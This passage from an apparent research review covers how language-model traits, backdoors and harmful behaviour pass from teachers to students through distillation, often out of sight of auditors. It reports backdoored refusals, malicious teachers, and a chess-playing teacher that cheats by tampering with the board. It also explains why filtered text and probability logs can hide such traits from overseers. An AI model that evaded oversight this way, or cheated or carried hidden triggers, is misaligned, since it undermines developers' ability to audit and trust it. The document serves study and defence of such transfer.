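An auditor could easily have missed these backdoors. None of the students repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, so a search for that sentence would not have flagged any of them. In 14 of 60 refusals, the larger Qwen students made up an excuse by treating the trigger as a mistake in the request, which looks like ordinary error checking. Another language model judged which answers were refusals, and human checkers agreed with it on 49 of 50 answers.

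The exam results don't show the same contrast. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, and the teachers had trained on a larger set that includes all of them. Their students' average score rose from 26.3% to 29.4% with sampled number lists and to 28.2% with output distributions over those lists. With Dolly answers, it rose to 31.1% for both sampled text and distributions.

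A three-point gain on this exam is weak evidence of transfer, because it is only six questions. The students started close to the 25% expected from guessing, and chance alone typically moves one student's score by about three points. The smallest Qwen student answered seven more questions correctly after training on number lists from a teacher that had studied the exam, but it also gained four questions from the lists of a teacher that hadn't.

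ARC-Challenge, a school science exam with 1,172 test questions, gives firmer evidence. The teachers were trained on a separate set of questions, so they could pass on skill at the exam but not its answers. The smallest Qwen student started at 50.0% and reached between 55.5% and 57.3% with all four combinations of file and signal. With a teacher that hadn't been trained for the exam, it scored between 47.4% and 52.0%. Sampled number lists alone raised its score to 56.3%. The Gemma students barely changed, but the Gemma teacher scored slightly lower than the original model, so it had no improvement to pass on.

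Mansurov's team suggest that training the teacher for an exam affects more of its output than a backdoor does. Exam training slightly changes the probabilities in many places, including in number lists. A backdoor is meant to change nothing until its trigger appears, so it leaves a much fainter trace in ordinary text.

### A file that contains the trigger

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that an overseer could have found by reading the training data. Of the 3,000 training prompts, 150 contained the trigger, and each of these was paired with the teacher's refusal. The researchers compared three kinds of student. The first learned from both the teacher's text and its output distributions, and the second from the text alone. The third was trained without a teacher, on human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the same 150 refusals.

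In one version of the experiment with Qwen models, the first kind of student refused 95% of triggered prompts, the second 62% and the third about 10%. The text transferred most of the backdoor, and the output distributions strengthened it.

The text-only student and the student without a teacher were trained on the same refusals and differed only in the 2,850 ordinary answers, so the teacher's harmless answers must have helped the student learn the backdoor. Sumit's team suspect that a related model's writing is easier for a student to imitate than human writing, which leaves more capacity for learning the few unusual examples. They didn't rewrite the human answers in the teacher's style to test this.

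Llama and Gemma students learned that version of the backdoor almost as well without a teacher, from the 150 refusals and human-written answers, so checking the teacher wouldn't have protected them. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend that an audit include a student trained on the same prompts without the teacher.

A student's backdoor can also be more or less specific to the trigger than its teacher's. The Qwen teachers in this version refused 99% of prompts containing a harmless string that resembled the trigger. Their students refused only 44% of those prompts, while still refusing 95% of the ones with the real trigger. In another version, Gemma students refused 26% of prompts with the wrong string, compared with 14% for their teachers. So an auditor who knows exactly when the teacher misbehaves still has to test the student.

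When the file contained no triggered prompts, Sumit's team found no sign of the backdoor in any student, including those that had learned from distributions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Mansurov's result, because the two teams used different measures. Sumit's team counted an answer only if it began with the teacher's exact refusal, and by that measure Mansurov's students would also have scored zero. The training differed too, with Sumit's students dividing their loss equally between text and distributions. Sumit's result therefore doesn't rule out that distributions can carry a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the file.

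### Skills passed on through unrelated text

Exam scores and refusals build on abilities the student already had to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues wanted a skill that no language model could have learned in pretraining, so they created a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. They used R² to measure how well a model had learned this rule. R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that the model's answers account for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0.

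The teacher, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, needed 50,000 examples to reach an R² of 0.92. It then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The researchers removed every text that contained a digit or a word from the task. They trained one student on the teacher's top 32 token probabilities at each position, with digits, number words and task words deleted, and a second student on the sampled tokens.

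The student that learned from distributions reached an R² of 0.38. A simple linear formula fitted to the task's own training examples scored 0.27, so the student had probably learned something about the network's more complicated behaviour. The student that learned from sampled text scored 0.00. It hadn't learned the rule for producing the answers, but it had learned their format. It answered with four whole numbers every time, while the original model did so in 0.1% of cases.

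These figures come from the most successful of three random networks. With the other two, the distribution-trained students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas. The students had clearly learned something about each network, but the evidence that they learned the more complicated part of the rule comes mainly from one network.

Sampled text worked much better for a skill that the student already had weakly. The same Qwen model correctly counted how often a letter appeared in a list of words 27.3% of the time. Dubiński's team trained a teacher to do this well and had it answer 11,000 general instructions, excluding any about letters or spelling. A student trained on the sampled answers reached 44.1%. When the team trained only the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers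 to the same prompts, scored 26.6%.

Restricting training to the attention layers, which isn't standard practice, made a large difference in several of these experiments. Changing the base model made an even larger difference. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, no better than its control, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it letter counting directly.

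Dubiński's team also trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. These teachers wrote number lists, and the researchers kept the half that were most characteristic of the teacher. Three students matched the teachers' distributions on about 90,000 lists each. They then used French for 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with a woman's name, an average of 23.5%, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. The students had learned both the behaviour and its condition from lists that contained no names and no French.

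The backdoor also passed through sampled tokens, but the file had to be 50 times larger. A student trained on 4.5 million number lists gave its first French answer after about 3.4 million of them. At one checkpoint it answered in French to 17.0% of prompts with a woman's name, and at the last checkpoint to 8.5%.

The factor of 50 is only a rough guide. The sampled-text experiment was a single run with a different kind of teacher and a different LoRA adapter. The students that matched distributions trained on each of their 90,000 lists 16 times, or about 1.4 million lists counting repeats, so the two experiments differed much less in the amount of training than in the amount of text.

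In the last experiment, the teacher played chess against a strong program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game. Three students were then trained to match the teacher's output distributions on 100,000 number lists, using only the 29 tokens that can appear in such lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't learned to cheat.

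The chess experiment had no student trained on sampled text, so it doesn't compare output distributions with sampled text. It shows that deleting suspicious words from the probability tables isn't enough. An overseer who read every entry used in training would have found only digits and separators.

### Is one vector enough?

The steering-vector explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* is plausible for a love of cats, but a single vector seems too simple to contain a function of four numbers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training vectors on the correct answers to the number and letter tasks. This gave the vectors a considerable advantage over the students, which had seen only unrelated text.

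| Test | Student trained on unrelated text | Vector trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, new whole numbers (R²) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Random network, numbers halfway between (R²) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random network, numbers written as words (R²) | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

On questions like those it had trained on, the vector did about as well as the student on the number task and somewhat worse at counting letters. It did much worse on unfamiliar questions, so the students had apparently learned something more general than the vector could provide.

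The researchers added each vector at only one layer and at the last token of the prompt, so vectors at several layers might do better. They also tried system prompts with instructions or worked examples, but none came close to matching the students. An overseer can't assume that a short prompt or a single vector will reproduce everything a student has inherited.

### Memorised facts

Output distributions can also reveal facts that the teacher has memorised, including facts about examples the student never sees. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) generated 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and randomly assigned each to one of 1,000 classes. They trained a version of GPT-2 to memorise the classes, then trained students on its output distributions for some of the sequences.

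No rule connected the sequences to their classes, so guessing would be right on 0.1% of the sequences a student hadn't seen. A student that had seen 20% of the list got 21.3% of the unseen sequences right. One that had seen 50% got 52.4% right, and one that had seen 80% got 65.2% right.

In the simplest version of this experiment, the teacher multiplies each of 1,600 input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The total is its logit, and the sign of the logit decides which of two classes the teacher assigns. Each logit gives the student one equation for the 1,600 unknown weights, so about 1,600 logits are enough to solve for all of them. The student can then work out every class that the teacher memorised. In a test with about 2,000 random examples, a student that had seen the logits for 80% of them got at least 99% of the others right.

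The class would give the student only the sign of each total. The totals themselves contain traces of everything else the teacher memorised, because the teacher uses the same weights for every example.

The size of the leak depended on the temperature. GPT-2's distributions were produced at a high temperature of 20. In a test with another small model, lowering the temperature to 0.1 meant that the students' performance no longer depended on the teacher. Setting the smallest entries in each distribution to zero also reduced the leak in small networks, so Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that top-K distillation may prevent some of it. All of their data was artificial.

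Sampled text can be a riskier signal than output distributions when the concern is real text that a model can recite. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a large Pythia model on a million passages from the web and used it to train smaller student models. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. Students trained on either signal reproduced 0.07% of passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size fine-tuned on the passages without a teacher.

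The student trained on the teacher's text could recite 50 passages that the teacher had memorised but the small model without a teacher had not. The student trained on distributions could recite 18 such passages. The teacher wrote the text by continuing the opening of each passage, always choosing its most probable token, so it copied memorised passages into the training file. The loss on that text pushed the student towards certainty about every word. A student that matches distributions can remain less certain if it can't fully imitate the teacher.

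An overseer who has the original passages can search the teacher's text for them, so this isn't hidden transfer. Such a search would not find the classes that leaked in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment.

### How repeated steps amplify the noise

If both signals push a student in the same direction on average, it is surprising that tens of thousands of examples don't average out the noise. Chen, Ding and colleagues examined this in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), using a setting where they knew exactly what the student should learn. Their teacher was an ordinary language model, and they gave it a favourite animal by adding a steering vector $\Delta_T$ to most of its layers. The student was the same model with its own vector, which started at zero. Training adjusted only that vector, so the researchers could compare it directly with the teacher's.

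Both kinds of student, one matching output distributions and the other trained on sampled tokens, used the same lists of numbers. With enough text, the first training step was nearly identical for the two signals and pointed well away from $\Delta_T$ in both cases. After many steps, the student that matched distributions recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while the student trained on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands.

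The derivation extends the earlier calculation for one small step. Here $J$ converts small changes in the vector, rather than in all the parameters, into changes in the logits at one position. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. The softmax turns this into a difference in probabilities, $\Lambda J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ depends on the probabilities the student currently gives. The gradient converts that difference back into a change in the vector by multiplying it by $J^\top$. Averaged over all positions, the first step for a student that matches distributions goes in the direction

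$$g_{\text{dist}} \approx F\Delta_T, \qquad F = \text{average of } J^\top \Lambda J$$

The matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction of the vector affects the number lists. For a student trained on $N$ sampled tokens, the first step also contains noise:

$$g_{\text{text}} \approx F\Delta_T + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon) \approx \frac{F}{N}$$

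When $N$ is large, the noise is small and the two steps nearly agree. But neither points towards $\Delta_T$, because $F$ enlarges the directions that strongly affect the number lists and shrinks the others.

Later steps correct this distortion. Consider a single direction in which $F$ multiplies by $\lambda$, called the curvature. Let $\delta$ be the teacher's component in that direction, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ the noise in it and $\eta$ the learning rate. After $k$ steps, the student's component is

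$$\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\right]\left(\delta + \frac{\varepsilon_\lambda}{\lambda}\right)$$

The bracket on the left starts near zero and approaches one as training continues, quickly where the curvature is high and slowly where it is low. When it reaches one, the student has fully undone the effect of $F$. It has recovered $\delta$, but it has also divided the noise by $\lambda$. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$, so the final error is typically

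$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N}}$$

The noise can be invisible at first and still ruin the result. For example, suppose there are 10,000 tokens and the teacher's vector has a component of 0.1 in each of two directions, one with high curvature and one with low.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's component | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Its contribution to the first step | 0.1 | 0.001 |
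| Typical noise in the first step | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Typical error after full inversion | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The first step is almost entirely in the high-curvature direction, where the noise is only a tenth of the signal. In the other direction, the noise is as large as the signal, but both are so small that they hardly affect the step. Training has to enlarge the signal there a hundredfold to recover the teacher's component, and this enlarges the noise by the same factor. The student then has an error of 0.1 in a component that should be 0.1. A student that matches distributions has no sampling noise to enlarge, so it recovers both components.

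Rereading the same file doesn't help, because the sampled tokens are the same on every pass. Reducing the error in the low-curvature direction to 0.01 would take a million tokens, a hundred times as many.

Stopping training early, before the noise grows, limits the damage, but the student then misses most of the low-curvature component. With a learning rate of 1, it recovers the high-curvature component in one step, but needs 100 steps to recover 63% of the low-curvature component and 500 to recover 99%. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a real model. With 500 number lists, the student trained on sampled tokens was closest to the teacher's vector after 100 steps. By step 1,000, its squared error was 2.8 times that of a student that had learned nothing. With each doubling of the number of lists, the best stopping point moved later, from 100 steps to 190, 330, 560 and 880.

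The student that matched distributions on 500 lists kept improving. After 10,000 steps, it had recovered 99% of the teacher's vector in the directions with the highest curvature and 77% in those with the lowest.

The derivation treats the model as approximately linear near its starting point, and the experiments trained a single vector rather than a LoRA adapter or all the parameters. The derivation may still help explain the backdoor results, because a backdoor that barely affects ordinary text should lie mostly in low-curvature directions, where sampling noise does the most damage. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the curvature of a backdoor.

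### How much text makes up for the noise

Sampled text might cover too few situations to identify the trait, or it might contain too few independent draws. Chen's team tested these explanations by comparing new prompts with new replies to the same 500 prompts. Both worked equally well for the same total number of replies, so the 500 prompts already covered enough situations and the student only needed more draws.

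*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* reports a similar pattern for students trained on sampled text with ordinary LoRA adapters. With 1,000 examples, the students' preference for the teacher's animal rose more than their preference for any alternative for only 2 of the 16 animals tested. With 40,000 examples, this rose to 14 of the 16. In a further test, the study kept training at 60,000 rows and varied only how many were distinct. More distinct examples strengthened the trait, so the effect of a larger file wasn't simply due to longer training.

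The same happened with a more dangerous trait. A system prompt made the teacher malicious, and its students trained on text unrelated to malice. Human judges rated 11.7% of the students' answers unsafe after 10,000 training examples, 25.3% after 20,000 and 38.0% after 40,000, compared with 3.3% for a control.

Training a student on a teacher's output distributions takes much less text to reach the same result than training it on sampled text. When Tang and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's distributions on text the students had written, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

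Sampling therefore slows hidden transfer without blocking it. The French backdoor needed millions of number lists to transfer through sampled tokens, while letter counting needed only 11,000 ordinary answers. Only the random network's function clearly failed to transfer, but Dubiński's team tried just one size of sampled dataset, about 260,000 texts that the student trained on 20 times. By Chen's account, repeated training on the same texts couldn't have removed the sampling noise, but more texts might have.

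Training a student on sampled text instead of output distributions gives some protection against faint traits, but this protection gradually weakens as the dataset grows. Small trial runs are therefore a poor guide to larger ones. A trait that doesn't show in a student trained on 1,000 samples could be obvious in one trained on 800,000, the number DeepSeek used.

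## On-policy distillation, where the student writes the text

In most of the experiments so far, the teacher wrote the training text, so anyone reading the file at least saw the teacher's own words. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only assigns probabilities to it. This lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes, which it can't do when it trains on the teacher's answers. If the student goes wrong halfway through a maths problem, the teacher's correct solution doesn't show how to continue from there. With on-policy distillation, the teacher can guide the student from that point, though Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when the student has started badly.

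### One training step

Tang and colleagues, whose Pythia students picked up animal preferences from number lists, also tested on-policy distillation. At each step, the student receives 32 prompts, each the first 64 tokens of a document from the Pile, the collection of text used to pretrain Pythia. It continues each prompt by up to 128 tokens, sampled from its own output distributions. The teacher generates no text and only computes an output distribution at every position of the continuation. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to bring its distributions at those positions closer to the teacher's. The updated student writes new continuations at the next step.

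The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence:

$$L_{\text{rev}} = \sum_{a \in V} p_\theta(a \mid c)\,\log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid c)}{q(a \mid c)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's, so a token that the student hardly ever writes counts for little. In the owl example, the teacher gives "owl" 15% and the student gives it 1%. Forward KL pushes the student's logit for "owl" up by 0.14, but reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.03. (This assumes that both models divide the leftover probability among the other words in the same proportions.)

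A cheaper version scores only the token $y$ that the student wrote:

$$L_{\text{token}} = -r \log p_\theta(y \mid c), \qquad r = \log \frac{q(y \mid c)}{p_\theta(y \mid c)}$$

Training treats the score $r$ as a fixed number. It is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and the update then makes the token more likely. If $r$ is negative, the update makes the token less likely. The owl example gives these results:

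| Student writes | How often | Score $r$ | Push on "owl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 30% | −0.18 | +0.002 |
| owl | 1% | +2.71 | +2.68 |
| another word | 29% | −0.37 | +0.004 |
| Average over all draws | | | +0.03 |

The average push equals the push from the full reverse KL, but nearly all of it comes from the one draw in a hundred in which the student writes "owl". A student that never wrote the word would get almost no direct push towards it, however high a probability the teacher gave it.

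### Developers' use of the method

This unevenness is a practical problem for developers. *DeepSeek-V4* cites noisy updates and unstable training as reasons to compare full distributions instead of scoring single tokens. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged their abilities into one student through on-policy distillation. The loss is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the student to each specialist. This stage completely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its previous model.

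*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merger of twelve specialists, also using full distributions, and cites earlier recipes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models also learned partly through on-policy distillation. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distilling a teacher's logits into these models produced better results than the four-stage training used for the largest ones, and took a tenth of the GPU hours.

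Smaller teams can use the method too. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several training tools that support it, including Hugging Face's TRL library and Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker. On-policy distillation is therefore an established part of training among developers who publish their recipes. Developers who don't publish may also use it, so there is no good estimate of how common it is overall.

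### What the stored text leaves out

If a developer keeps only the text from such a run, the file contains the prompts and the student's writing. The teacher influenced the student only through its probabilities, which are lost unless someone logs them or can recompute them.

To recompute the scores from a dozen specialists, an overseer needs the exact teachers, the exact text and a list of which specialist scored which prompt. The text is hard to recreate because the version of the student that wrote it existed for only one training step. DeepSeek's system logs each token as the student writes it, so that an interrupted job can resume, but it clears from memory the bulky data attached to each token as soon as a small batch has used it.

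A log could be small. In a standard run of the Pythia experiments, the student wrote 20,000 continuations of at most 128 tokens each, for a maximum of about 2.6 million positions. At two bytes per number, storing the teacher's probability for each token written would take 5 megabytes. Storing its top ten tokens at each position, with their probabilities, would take about 100 megabytes, and storing its full distributions would take about 260 gigabytes.

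The smallest of these logs would record all of the teacher's signal for the loss that takes less compute. But it would be of little use to a reader, because it would show the probability the teacher gave to each word the student wrote without showing which words the teacher gave a higher probability.

### A love of bears in ordinary prose

To make teachers for these experiments, Tang's team fine-tuned models on about 8,000 invented documents that mentioned in passing how popular an animal was. One document gave advice on children's party themes and mentioned that bears were often a favourite. Each control student had a placebo teacher, trained on similar documents without animals. The version of Pythia-160M trained on the bear documents gave "bear" a probability of 27.6% after openings such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the", compared with 0.1% for the original model.

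The team filtered animals out of the students' training text in two ways. It rejected any prompt whose source passage contained one of 238 words, including the names of 98 animals. During training, it dropped any continuation that mentioned an animal or a related word such as "cub" or "grizzly". The team then used another language model to check a sample of what remained for references to the teacher's animal, including subtle ones. The model flagged 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls'.

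The preference still passed to the students. After only about 5,000 continuations, every student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did. The median gain at that point was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal, and peaked at 16 to 43 points with 20,000 to 60,000 continuations. Training also made the students noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but the controls got worse by about as much without acquiring the preference.

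With the number of training steps held fixed, a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave. This test used forward KL on real passages from the Pile instead of the students' own writing. The result probably applies to on-policy training as well, because real passages transferred about as much as the students' text in a separate comparison. An overseer reading the training data could therefore see only a few hundred texts, all written by people.

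Using different base models for the teacher and student also gave less protection here than it did with number lists. The love of bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including Pythia with AMD's version of OLMo and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more from the teacher with a different base model than from one that shared its own.

The strength of a teacher's preference doesn't reliably predict how much of it students will inherit. When the invented documents expressed the love of bears in the first person, the teacher became more biased than with third-person documents, but its students inherited less of the bias. Moving the remark about bears from the end of each document to the start hardly changed the teacher's bias but greatly reduced how much the students inherited. These comparisons used only one animal and one small model.

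The screen discarded about 25% of the continuations written by students of biased teachers, compared with about 4% for the controls. The 25% is an overall figure, and the share rose during training, as one would expect if these students were increasingly writing about the animal. Someone who received only the cleaned text would miss this, but a count of rejected continuations would have shown that something was changing.

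### Evidence in the top ten

Tang and colleagues then computed the forward KL loss over only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. Using fewer tokens could increase transfer, which peaked when K was between 5 and 30.

Part of the reason may be that this loss inflates the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. In the owl example, the top three tokens together have 80% of the teacher's probability. The shortened loss is lowest when the student gives those three tokens all of its probability, which raises the target for "owl" from 15% to about 19%. So wherever the animal is among the kept tokens, the student learns to favour it more than the teacher does.

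To test whether the preference passed through the animal's name, the team removed the 43 single-token spellings of ten animal names, including "bear", from the loss at K = 10. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control level when teacher and student shared a base model. Almost none remained when the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was the larger Pythia-410M. Related words such as "cub" were still in the loss, so the remaining transfer may not have been strictly subliminal.

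Most of this transfer was thus fairly direct. The student wrote ordinary prose, but at some positions where it had written something else, the teacher gave "bear" a noticeable probability. This was visible in the teacher's probabilities but not in the text.

The evidence in those probabilities was strong. The biased teacher placed tokens related to its animal among its ten most likely more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did on the same text. To use invented rates, if "bear" appears in the untuned model's top ten at one position in 100,000 and in the teacher's at one in 1,000, an overseer who randomly samples 10,000 positions would expect to find it about ten times in the teacher's lists and probably not at all in the untuned model's. Even a small sample of the log would therefore be enough to detect a trait this visible.

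An overseer who read only the teacher's lists could still miss the animal's name, which wasn't among the 20 tokens that appeared most often in the top ten. Fine-tuning had also changed how often many other tokens appeared there, and most of those changes were unrelated to animals. A rare word stands out only when someone divides its frequency in the teacher's lists by its frequency in a comparison model's lists.

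The team compared the teacher with the model they had made it from, so the two differed only by some fine-tuning on invented documents. A commercial teacher differs from its base model in far more ways, because it has also learned to chat, reason and refuse. Dividing its word frequencies by the base model's would produce a long list of words whose frequency had changed, most of them harmless. A teacher with the same training apart from the trait would be a better comparison, but an overseer can hardly ask for one without already suspecting the trait.

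An overseer who sorts every token by this ratio doesn't have to think of bears beforehand, as they would to count one chosen word. Someone must still recognise that "bear" is out of place, and the trait must have a characteristic word. A willingness to accept harm to people has no such word. In Tang and Yen's science answers, the tokens that separated the harm-accepting teacher from the harm-avoiding one included "how" and "rather", which wouldn't look suspicious in a top-ten list.

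### Teachers that give harmful advice

The best evidence on a dangerous trait comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice or finance tutoring. The student models started as the original, well-behaved model and trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 topics. One group learned from the teacher's text and another from its full distributions over that text, after an AI judge had removed harmful answers. A third group wrote its own answers, and the teacher scored only the tokens these students wrote.

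The table gives the share of answers that were harmful but coherent, averaged over twelve kinds of test question. For each method, the researchers chose the best of six learning rates.

| Model | Teacher | Sampled text | Full distributions | On-policy, one score per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

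The students trained only on their own text became more harmful than those trained on the teacher's answers. One score per token also transferred about as much as the full distributions did, which is surprising for such a noisy signal. Askin and colleagues suggest that the scores work well because they apply to text the student is likely to write. The form of the noise may also help. When the teacher and student give a token the same probability, its score is zero and it doesn't change the student, whereas training on sampled text raises the probability of every sampled token. The on-policy student also writes new text on each pass, so it doesn't repeatedly fit the chance features of one sample.

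The researchers tested whether the students had become harmful because they occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher's scores encouraged it. They had the judge remove doubtful answers before each update. This removed 15% to 20% of the answers but changed the students' harmfulness by less than one percentage point in all three models. Evidently, harmfulness doesn't depend on a few telltale words as the push towards owls does in the owl example. There, dropping every continuation that contained "owl" would remove nearly all of the push under the loss that takes less compute.

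The training prompts were harmless, but they included requests for advice on other topics, which made them related to the trait. A teacher that gives bad medical advice will probably assign higher probabilities to bad advice on other topics too. When Llama students were trained on maths problems instead, 24.5% of their test answers were harmful, compared with 67.2% after the broader prompts and 6.7% for the original model. (These figures cover only four kinds of question, on which harmful answers were more common.) The teachers and students also shared a base model, so the study doesn't show whether harmfulness would pass between model families as easily as the love of bears did.

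In two further experiments, neither the teacher nor the student being trained wrote the text, and the student was trained to match the teacher's full distributions over it. In the first, Llama students trained on reference solutions to 2,000 maths problems, with a harmful teacher supplying the probabilities, gave harmful answers to 21.8% of the same test questions. The second started with harmful students and trained them on 800 of the answers that had made them harmful, with the original, well-behaved model as the teacher. The rate of harmful answers fell from 75.3% to 3.3% for the Llama students and from 70.1% to 0.4% for the Qwen students. Someone who saw only the two sets of text would probably have approved the maths solutions and rejected the harmful answers.

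## Matched hidden states

A student that matches hidden states learns from the teacher's intermediate calculations as well as from its output. Developers who train language models this way usually also have the student match the teacher's output distributions. An overseer therefore needs to know whether matching hidden states passes on anything that matching output distributions alone would not.

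### Pairing layers of different sizes

The teacher usually has more layers than the student, so the developer must choose which ones to pair. Dhakal and colleagues paired layers at the same relative depth. If the student has $L_S$ layers and the teacher has $L_T$, student layer $l$ imitates teacher layer

$$l' = \operatorname{round}\left(l \times \frac{L_T}{L_S}\right)$$

Their smallest GPT-2 student has 12 layers and its teacher has 48, so the student's layer 2 imitated the teacher's layer 8, layer 4 imitated layer 16, and so on up to layers 10 and 40. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) paired only the middle layers, for example the 9th of a student's 18 layers with the 17th of the teacher's 34.

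Two layers at the same relative depth don't necessarily have the same function, but the choice of which layers to match seems to matter little for performance. Dhakal's team scored students by how much their answers overlapped with reference answers. On one set of instructions, a student scored 25.2 after matching five evenly spaced layers, 24.9 after matching the first five and 25.1 after matching the last five. Without layer matching, it scored 23.2.

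The teacher's hidden states are also usually longer than the student's, so Romero's team used a learned projection $W$ in *FitNets*. In Guigon's study, the teacher's hidden states had 2,560 numbers and the smaller student's had 640. A matrix can turn 640 numbers into 2,560, but the results can vary in at most 640 independent directions, leaving at least 1,920 directions of the teacher's hidden state unmatched. Training adjusts the matrix to reduce the overall error, so it will tend to match the directions in which the teacher's hidden states vary most and neglect those in which they vary less.

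In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoided a width mismatch between teacher and student by building students from layers copied from the teacher.

### Squared error, cosine and relational losses

Let $t_i$ be the teacher's hidden state at position $i$ and $s_i$ the student's after any projection. The squared-error loss from *FitNets* adds up $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t_i - s_i \rVert^2$ over all positions. A cosine loss compares only the directions of the two vectors:

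$$L_{\text{cos}} = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{t_i \cdot s_i}{\lVert t_i \rVert\,\lVert s_i \rVert}\right)$$

A relational loss measures the distance $d$ between each pair of positions within one model, then compares it with the same distance in the other model:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \sum_{i<j} \bigl(d(t_i,t_j) - d(s_i,s_j)\bigr)^2$$

Matching the distances between hidden states within each model needs no projection, because it never compares a student vector directly with a teacher vector. *MTA* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses cosine distance. It compares the distances between words in the lower layers and between whole phrases in the higher ones, and gives more weight to words and phrases that are important in the teacher model.

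Suppose the teacher's hidden states at two positions are (3, 4) and (4, −3). The losses judge three invented students very differently:

| Student's hidden states | Difference from the teacher | Squared error | Cosine | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) and (8, −6) | Both twice as long | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, 3) and (3, 4) | Both turned by 90 degrees | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| (4, 3) and (4, −3) | First one slightly off | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

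Squared error compares the values of the student's and teacher's hidden states, a cosine loss compares their directions, and a relational loss compares only how each model's states are arranged relative to one another. A learned projection blurs these distinctions, because the right matrix can undo a doubling or rotation of the states before the loss compares them.

The length of hidden-state vectors causes difficulty in current models. Guigon's team found that the average squared entry of a hidden state was about 300,000 in the teacher's middle layer and 100,000 in the middle layer of a small Gemma model. They therefore scaled the vectors to a common length before computing squared error. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so their loss is in effect a cosine loss.

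Dhakal's team object to squared error because it treats every direction alike. An error in one direction may change the model's probabilities a lot, while an error of the same size in another direction barely changes them. Their method, DistillLens, first multiplies each hidden state by its own model's output matrix and applies the softmax, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives every matched layer a table of probabilities over the vocabulary. The student's table $q$ then has to match the teacher's table $p$ under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average $m$:

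$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

This loss penalises errors in both directions, whereas forward KL does little to correct a student that gives an unlikely token too much probability. If teacher and student share a vocabulary, the two tables also have the same length, even when the models have different widths. Pham and colleagues describe an earlier method, feature dynamics distillation, which also uses the output matrix and, in addition, matches how the result changes between layers.

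### The record an auditor would find

Guigon's team stored one hidden state of 2,560 numbers and the teacher's 128 highest logits as targets for each position. At two bytes per number, the hidden state takes 5,120 bytes and the logits, with their token numbers, take 512. Unlike logits, the numbers in a hidden state have no order of importance, so the developer has to keep them all. The team used a single layer partly because of storage limits.

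An auditor who opened this file would see the highest-scoring tokens and, beside them, thousands of numbers without labels.

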